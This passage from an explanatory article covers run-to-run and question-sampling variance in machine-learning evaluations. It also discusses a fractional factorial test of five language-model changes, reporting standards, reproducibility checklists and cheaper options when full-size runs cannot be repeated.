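The formulas treat *s* as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs, so the smaller numbers in the table should be a little higher.

The correlation may be below 0.5. When Crane ran one model on two processors with the same seeds, the scores correlated at slightly less than 0.5, and scores from two different networks may correlate even less. The same seed does not give different designs the same starting weights. Bouthillier and colleagues still recommend pairing when in doubt, because it does no harm.

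Detecting the 0.17-point difference between the two name taggers that Reimers and Gurevych compared would take about 25 unpaired runs of each system. Detecting the median published gain on TrecQA would take about 50 runs of each model, if new models vary as much as Crane's. With five runs per method, a team can reliably detect only gains of about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

The team should choose the number of runs before seeing any results. If it keeps adding runs until the difference becomes significant, it will find false gains more than 5% of the time. Testing several variants or benchmarks and reporting only the significant ones has the same effect.

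### Variation across runs and across test questions

Repeating an experiment with many seeds can show that a gain recurs on one set of test questions, but the gain might not carry over to other questions of the same kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. Repeating the test always puts B 2 points ahead, but A could easily lead on another 100 questions.

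| Will the gain recur with… | What to compare | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| newly trained models? | Scores from pairs of training runs | Other questions |
| new questions of the same kind? | Both models' results, question by question | Other training runs |
| new answers from the same models? | Several answers to each question | Other questions and training runs |

To cover both training runs and questions, a team can train *R* pairs of models and test them all on the same questions. The variance of the average gain is then

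s_run² / R + s_item²,

where s_run is the standard deviation of the gain between pairs of runs, and s_item is the error due to the choice of questions. If s_run is 1 point and s_item is 1.5, five pairs give a standard error of 1.57 points and 50 pairs give 1.51. At that stage the team needs more questions, not more seeds.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the error from the choice of questions. For a model that gets a share *p* of *N* independent questions right, the standard error is

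√(p(1 − p) / N).

An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. To compare two models, a team should subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so this error is usually smaller than the one calculated by treating the two scores as independent.

Wang calculated the smallest difference between two models that can be established on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. If both models score around 50%, the difference must be at least about 11 points in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the results by problem reduces this minimum to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

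Wang found that, as a rule of thumb, if two models each answer every question once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For the 30 questions of one year's AIME, that is about 9 points at 50% accuracy, so a gain would have to be around 18 points, or two standard errors, to stand out. On MATH-500, the 7.7-point difference between correct and coin-toss rewards is about four standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it, although another pair of training runs might give a different result.

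The standard error needs a further correction when questions come in groups. In DROP, a reading benchmark, several questions share a passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with this correction and 0.44 without it. The Children's Book Test would need the same correction because neighbouring questions have overlapping passages.

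Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 independent questions. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, because this can change the average score and make results vary more from one question to another. Averaging several answers to each question at the normal temperature is better.

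A significance test across a benchmark's questions cannot replace repeated training with different seeds. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, and on one benchmark of factual questions found more significant differences than chance in the questions would produce. There were fewer on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings. Researchers therefore have to measure how much variation the seed adds on each benchmark.

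These methods are old, but many evaluations still don't use them. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Solomon Messing found this year that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and grouped comparisons directly from evaluation results.

### Five ingredients in one experiment

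Developers usually want to combine several published improvements, each of which may have been tested against a different baseline. In Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, a study from November, one researcher tested five changes to a small language model together:

- experts, which replace one large block of the network with many small ones and use only a few for each token;
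- the Muon optimiser in place of AdamW for most weights;
- a hybrid design that replaces six of eight attention layers with a type of recurrent memory;
- extra normalisation, which keeps the sizes of internal values steady;
- a gate that can weaken the output of each attention layer.

Each of the five changes can be on or off, which gives 32 combinations. Sengupta trained 16 of them, chosen so that every change was on in half and every pair of changes occurred equally often in all four on-off arrangements. This is a fractional factorial design. Training each combination with two seeds gave 32 runs, and every run contributed to the estimate of every change's effect. Testing the changes one at a time with the same precision would take 96 runs, 16 of the baseline and 16 for each change.

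The models used about 51 million parameters per token and trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The table shows how much each change altered the loss (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better), averaged over the other changes.

| Change | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| Muon | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| Hybrid design | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
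| Gate | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |

Sengupta estimated a margin of error of ±0.0043 for the average of the two seeds, so the first four changes clearly helped and the gate made no detectable difference on average. But adding the gate alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019. A researcher who tested only this would have reported a gain about as large as the average gain from extra normalisation.

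Some pairs of changes interacted. Taken at face value, the results imply that the hybrid design lowered the loss by 0.049 with AdamW but only 0.024 with Muon. The gate lowered it by 0.010 with AdamW and raised it by 0.013 with Muon, so a team could adopt or reject the gate depending on its optimiser.

These readings are uncertain because Sengupta ran only half of the combinations. The estimate for the gate and Muon also contains any joint effect of the other three changes, and more seeds can't separate the two. Sengupta notes that the simple reading holds only if such higher-order effects are small, but the gate's result on the baseline suggests that they may not be. If only single changes and pairs mattered, the change from adding the gate alone would be about +0.001, based on the first seed's results. The measured change was −0.019, and the gap is about four times the expected noise. Running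 the other 16 combinations would allow these effects to be separated.

The second seed showed that the main effects and the larger interactions recur. It also gave a direct estimate of the noise, a standard deviation of 0.0036 per run. With only one seed, Sengupta had to infer the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most were zero. That estimate was 0.020, which would have hidden the benefit of extra normalisation and all the interactions.

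Two seeds give little information about how much each combination varies or whether some combinations occasionally fail. They also can't correct a confounded comparison. The models with experts had about three times as many total parameters, although they used a similar number for each token, so some of their advantage may come from size. Sengupta tuned the learning rate for each optimiser but not for each design, and used the same validation text for tuning and final scores.

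Sengupta also found that a very low loss during development came from a software fault that let the model use information from the next token when predicting it. Sengupta detected the leak by changing later tokens and checking whether earlier predictions changed. Rerunning the faulty program with other seeds might only have reproduced the false gain.

### What to report

A paper should give the score of every run, or at least the number of runs and the mean and standard deviation of their scores. It should also say what varied between runs. The NeurIPS guidelines for authors, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), ask for this and for a statement of whether error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. With nine runs, the standard error is a third of the standard deviation, so mistaking it for the standard deviation makes the results look a third as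 variable as they are.

Recording software versions and hardware makes a result easier to repeat. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different graphics processors and versions of PyTorch, so they restricted their experiments to specific hardware and software. They also checked that each program gave the same result when they repeated a run or interrupted and resumed it, which uncovered many bugs. They still couldn't get identical results from the image-segmentation program. A gain that appears only with one version of PyTorch is a narrow result, even if others can reproduce it.

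Releasing the model's answer to each test question takes little extra work and lets other researchers make paired comparisons, correct for grouped questions or apply a different scoring rule without retraining anything. Wang used such data to compare more than 100,000 pairs of models. For models that run on a company's servers and may change, Baltes and colleagues recommend saving the full interaction logs and including an openly available model as a baseline.

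### Whether checklists change practice

Many conferences now ask authors to fill in a checklist about such details. In 2019, NeurIPS added one to its submission process and began to expect code with accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% the year before to 74.4%. ICML reached 67% in 2019 by encouraging authors to submit code, so part of the rise at NeurIPS may reflect a wider trend.

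Progress on error bars was less clear. Researchers answered that error bars did not apply to 36% of NeurIPS submissions, although they gave theory as the main subject of only 9%. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported more information on eight of ten items than in 50 papers from 2018 that researchers had checked by hand. Reporting then hardly changed from one conference to the next. The early increase is uncertain because authors filled in the later checklists themselves. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed that code was present in only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. In the language-processing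 data, papers whose authors answered "yes" to everything were accepted less often than the general trend would predict, perhaps because some authors had ticked every box without checking.

Authors can answer the NeurIPS checklist honestly and still leave a weak comparison in place. Under the current instructions, reproduced in *Lost in the Request* (2026), papers without a checklist are rejected, but authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of computation error bars would require. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answered "no" on error bars although it used three seeds, and reported the average and the best result instead. It could have reported the standard deviation without any further training.

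Checks by other people do not always help. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences. Only about 18% had code that was available and ran, and introducing committees to check code brought no significant improvement.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes a stricter process that had better results at the STAI-X 2026 conference. For each table and figure, authors gave the command that produces it, the expected output and how much a repeat run might differ. An AI agent tested these statements, and the conference kept papers with unresolved problems out of its proceedings. Reviewers eventually closed every issue, although full reproduction remained unverified in some cases. The conference had only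 36 papers and no comparison group, but the risk of exclusion gave authors a much stronger reason to fix problems than a tick-box does.

Keita and Homan want an independent service to sign a record of every training run, including failed ones. This would make it harder to run a method many times and report only the best score. They have built such a system, but it can't detect runs that authors make outside it, and it doesn't prevent unfair comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

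### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Training a large language model once can use a team's whole budget, so a rule that requires 63 runs would exclude such work. Pineau and colleagues heard a similar objection to sharing code, and replied that other groups had reproduced the BERT language model and the Go-playing system AlphaGo within months. That helps to establish a result later, but the original team still has to decide what it can claim now. It has several cheaper options:

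| Option | What it can support | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Tune once, then vary everything else | The gain with those settings | Whether another search would give the same gain |
| Repeat the comparison with small models | The gain and its variation at that size | Whether either is similar at full size |
| Repeat only the fine-tuning | The gain from one pretrained model | The gain from other pretrained models |
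| Average several checkpoints of one run | A steadier score for that run | The effect of a new seed |
| Compare two finished models question by question | Which model is better on such questions | Whether the method caused the difference |
| Test several changes in a fractional factorial design | The average effect of each change | Which of several mixed interactions is real |

Averaging over checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training, can make a difference between training runs much easier to detect. Wang compared two runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With one checkpoint per run, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. But each run's five checkpoints shared the same start, so a lucky start could have affected all five.

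Variation between seeds is most practical to measure on small models, but gains can shrink as models get larger, as the speed-ups of newer optimisers over AdamW did. Running the comparison at several sizes shows whether the gain is shrinking before the team pays for the full-size run.

If the team can run each method only once at full size, it can still test whether the new model outscores the old one by more than the choice of test questions would explain. It should then limit its claim to those two models and report the small-scale repeats as separate evidence that the method caused the gain.
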